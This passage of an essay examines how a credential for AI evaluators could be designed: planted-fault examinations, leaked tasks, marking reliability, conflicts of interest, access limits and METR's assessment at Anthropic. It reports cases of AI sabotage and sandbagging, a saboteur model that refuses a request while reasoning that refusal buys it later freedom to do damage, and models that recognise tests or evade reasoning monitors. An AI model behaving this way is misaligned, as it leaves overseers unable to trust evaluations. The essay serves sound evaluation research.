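Doubling the number of tasks slightly raises a strong candidate's chance of passing and cuts a weak candidate's chance by two-thirds. If 40% of candidates are strong and find 80% of faults, while the rest find 50%, strong candidates make up 77% of those who pass the shorter examination and 91% of those who pass the longer one. Neither examination is good at sorting candidates who fall between these two levels.

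These figures depend on the tasks being independent. Suppose the 20 faults come in four groups of five, and one technique reveals every fault in a group. A candidate then finds all five faults in a group or none of them, and must find three groups to pass. The strong candidate's chance of passing falls to 82% and the weak one's rises to 31%, so this examination is worse than one with ten independent tasks. The issuer should count the different kinds of fault as well as the total number of faults.

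The examination also needs systems with nothing wrong. Without them, a candidate could report a fault in every system and never miss one. In its first phase, the sandbagging team flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two bad ones, which in real work could delay three harmless products and release a harmful one. If the issuer adds ten clean systems and allows at most two false alarms, a careful candidate who raises false alarms on 10% of clean systems would meet the limit 93% of the time. A careless candidate who raises them on 40% would meet it 17% of the time. The careful candidate, if they also find 80% of faults, would pass the whole examination 85% of the time, so adding clean systems would cause a few good evaluators to fail.

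Time is the main constraint on an examination. The researcher who identified the saboteurs spent an average of 24 minutes on each model, working from conversations the agent had already produced, so 30 systems would take 12 hours. The sandbagging team spent 32 person-hours per model in its first phase alone, so 30 systems would take 960 person-hours. An examination can therefore cover faults that a good evaluator finds in under an hour, but it can hardly cover those that take a team several weeks.

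### Objections to planted faults

Planted faults may not resemble real ones, a problem well known to software engineers, who have used fault seeding since the 1970s. Suppose a tester finds 16 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones. If real faults are as likely to be found as planted ones, there were about 15 real faults and three remain. If they are half as likely to be found, there were about 30, and 18 remain.

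The AuditBench results illustrate how much the choice of fault matters. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised one planted behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts, but recognised another, deferring to users, in only 17 of 64. This agent would pass an examination with ten faults as easy as the first more than 99% of the time, and one with ten faults as hard as the second less than 1% of the time. Success also varied greatly with the method the researchers used to plant the behaviour.

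The best reply is to plant copies of faults that evaluators have encountered in real systems. An exam for evaluators of medical AI, for example, could include the miscounted polyps from the hospital in Singapore. The issuer could then have someone repeat part of the candidates' real work to check whether high scorers also do better there. Until an issuer has done this, its certificate should say "planted faults" rather than "faults".

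Tasks also leak, and researchers often publish them on purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model from the exercise with four teams, along with its training data. That is good for research, but examiners can no longer use the model to test people they don't know, who may already have studied it. If six of the 20 tasks leaked, the candidate who finds half of the faults would need to solve only eight of the other 14, and her chance of passing would rise from 6% to 40%.

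Even a leaked list of possible faults would be a problem. The AuditBench agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. The list of possible behaviours is public and has only 14 entries. A human candidate marked the same way could name any ten and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. With ten tasks and a pass mark of seven, she would pass about 69% of the time. An issuer should allow only one or two guesses per model and keep its list secret.

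New tasks are becoming quicker to build. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers, told VentureBeat that making the model for the 2025 exercise took several months. Less than a year later, *AuditBench* included 56 models. Each new task still needs a trial with real evaluators before anyone knows how hard it is.

The third objection is that testing whether Helen can get past a model's safeguards might require the issuer to let her extract harmful content, such as instructions for a cyberattack. In most cases the issuer can use a harmless substitute, instructing the model to withhold a nonsense word or refuse to discuss gardening and asking Helen to get past the refusal. But this would not test whether she could recognise a dangerous answer. The minority of evaluators who would need that skill could take a separate test in a secure room after a background check.

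### Reporting results and their limits

Evaluators now often receive an AI-written summary of thousands of conversations, and they need to know when not to trust it. In the exercise with saboteurs, the agent's overall report exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but Treutlein and colleagues explain that these findings got lost when the agent combined them. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

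An issuer could easily copy this situation. It could give each candidate the same 200 conversations and a summary that omits the three worst, then ask for a corrected report. The candidate would also state how likely each system is to be faulty. In the sandbagging game, the team won clearly only if it gave every bad model at least a 90% probability of being bad and every clean one no more than 50%. The referee also had to rate the legibility of the evidence behind each accusation at least four out of seven.

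A simple way to mark probabilities is to square the gap between the stated probability of a fault and the truth, counted as 1 for a faulty system and 0 for a clean one. A candidate who answers 97% loses 0.0009 points if the system is faulty and 0.94 if it is clean. A candidate who answers 50% every time loses 0.25 points per system, so passing has to require an average loss well below that.

The written part is harder to mark because examiners may disagree about it. Suppose two examiners each pass 80 out of 100 reports and give the same verdict on 76. If they had passed reports at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). They therefore agreed on only 8 more reports than expected by chance, out of a possible 32. This ratio, called kappa, is 0.25, which is poor.

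There are few published measurements of how much AI evaluators agree with one another. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports agreement on a much simpler task, deciding whether a document belonged in its review of AI audits. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents. Most of the documents they screened were irrelevant, so chance could account for much of that agreement.

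Experienced evaluators can also read the same evidence differently. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those who worked on the assessment thought the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before. Reporting such a judgement as the view of most assessors is honest, but an examiner could not fairly fail a candidate who agreed with the minority.

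The issuer should give most of the marks for things that two examiners can check in the same way, such as whether the candidate stated the sample size and what she could not see, whether she reported her failed attempts, and whether her conclusions match her figures. Before using the exam paper, the issuer should have two examiners mark 100 reports separately and publish the kappa, which measures how much they agree beyond chance. Candidates can still learn to fill in every expected heading, as with any written report, but a correction to a misleading summary is harder to fake.

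A good result would show that Helen can report accurately when nobody is pressuring her, but not whether Fenwick's director would interfere with her report.

### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

An examination can test whether an evaluator knows the rules, but not whether she will follow them. If a question describes a developer offering her a job halfway through an audit, she can give the right answer even if she would accept the job. Staff at Ernst & Young cheated on the ethics examination, and in Gujarat the same certified audit firms reported honestly or falsely depending on who hired and checked them.

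A clean disciplinary record is weak evidence that an evaluator follows the rules if few violations are caught. Suppose 10% of evaluators break the rules and the credential's issuer catches one in 20 of them. Among evaluators with a clean record, 90.5% have kept the rules, compared with 90% of all evaluators. The record would be much stronger evidence if someone regularly inspected the evaluators' work.

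Confidentiality also depends on the employer's security, since even an evaluator who never repeats a secret can have one stolen. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

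An evaluator's independence depends on who the client is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Helen might meet this condition when evaluating Anthropic but not Google. An issuer can truthfully state that she has signed a code of conduct and that it has upheld no complaint against her, but she should disclose her financial interests in each report she writes.

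### That a system is safe

No personal credential can certify that a system is safe, however good the examination, partly because evaluators rarely test the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assess the model, while only 3% assess the full system. A hospital's model might summarise every report perfectly while the software around it attaches the summary to the wrong patient.

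For the most serious risks, there is also no agreed method in which an evaluator could be certified as competent. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Nobody has settled how to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and a company's training may have only taught its models to do well on the available tests. Evaluators can still gather evidence and criticise a company's reasoning, but an issuer cannot set a pass mark for verification that experts do not know how to do.

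### That the evaluator had enough access

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a property of the AI system and the organisation around it. It depends partly on whether records exist, whether someone can trace decisions through them, and whether an auditor can obtain them, none of which Helen controls.

Access can matter more than skill. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and Helen, a certified evaluator, is testing it. With full access she would find the fault 80% of the time, so if she finds nothing, the chance that it is there falls to about 2%. If she can only send the system messages, she would find the fault 20% of the time, and finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%, even though she holds the same certificate.

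Even when an evaluator has access, readers may not be able to check her conclusions. METR's work at Anthropic is the best recent example, because the access was unusually deep. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from August to October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

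This access changed what METR could find out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

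Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have less evidence to judge by than METR had. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

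Readers can still check some of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can dispute those choices, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and they can't judge whether METR chose the best one.

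Redaction does not have to go this far. For its earlier report on four companies, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Conversely, someone who tests a model that anybody can download may learn nothing about the company that made it, but a reader with enough computing power can repeat every step.

A credential should be most valuable when readers can check little for themselves, because they then have to rely more on the evaluator. But it would have to certify the skill the evaluation requires. A certificate for finding planted faults in chatbots would be very weak evidence that someone can estimate how fast a company's research is accelerating. A second evaluator with the same access would give readers better evidence than a certificate for the first.

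### That a model behaved normally under test

An evaluator can do everything correctly and still get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks it identifies as tests. If it identifies every test, an evaluator who runs 1,000 of them should expect to see one case of misbehaviour. Her report would describe the tests accurately but understate the rate in real use by a factor of 50.

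Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more of these signs. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These signs don't prove that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly in Apollo's tests when it suspected an evaluation. But a model that shows no such signs might still behave differently outside tests, because it may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

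One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows why good behaviour can be hard to interpret. An employee in a simulated conversation ordered it to release another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom to do damage later. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would. The auditors could read that reasoning, but somebody who saw only the refusal would have marked it as a pass. Treutlein and colleagues list models that notice tests and behave well during them as a gap in their experiment.

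A credential issuer could examine whether an evaluator makes tests realistic and looks for signs that a model has detected the test. It could secretly include a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks artificial, and see whether the evaluator notices. Passing would be good evidence that the evaluator takes the problem seriously, but they could still be fooled by the next model they test.

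### A certificate that claims only what the issuer tested

A certificate cannot cover access, pay or the behaviour of a particular model, so the evaluator has to disclose these in each report. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form for this in *Audit Cards*. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work.

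They then looked at 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. The table shows how many contained each kind of information.

| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| The auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Access, computing power, time and other resources | 7 of 20 |
| The auditors' background, such as their record of past evaluations | 3 of 20 |
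| How auditors were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 of 20 |
| When the findings would become out of date | None |

Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations. They acknowledge that readers cannot easily verify such disclosures. A personal certificate could help with the first row, because a reader can check it with the issuer. For the last row, Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For a hospital's tool, one condition might be that nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

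The same principle applies to the certificate. Its wording should let the hospital see what Helen did in the examination, what she was allowed to use and how often a weaker candidate would have passed. An issuer might write:

> On 12–14 January 2027, Helen Marsh took our supervised examination in finding planted faults in AI systems that summarise medical text. She passed a three-hour written paper on experimental design and statistics, and this result is valid until January 2032. She then tested 30 systems, of which 20 had one planted fault each and 10 had none. She found 16 of the 20 faults (pass mark 14) and reported a fault in one of the 10 clean systems (limit 2). She could send messages to the systems and change their instructions, but she could not see their weights or training data. She used AI tools that we supplied. Her result in this practical test is valid until January 2028.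 If the tasks are independent, someone who finds half of such faults has about a 6% chance of reaching the pass mark. We do not yet know how well this examination predicts success in finding faults in real systems. She also corrected a misleading summary of 200 conversations, and two examiners who marked her report separately both passed it. She has signed our code of conduct, but we have not tested whether she follows it. Our public register lists every complaint that we have upheld. We did not test whether she can draw out abilities that a system hides or break through its safeguards. This certificate is not evidence that any system she has tested is safe, that a client gave her enough access to test it properly, or that it behaved in her tests as it does in use.
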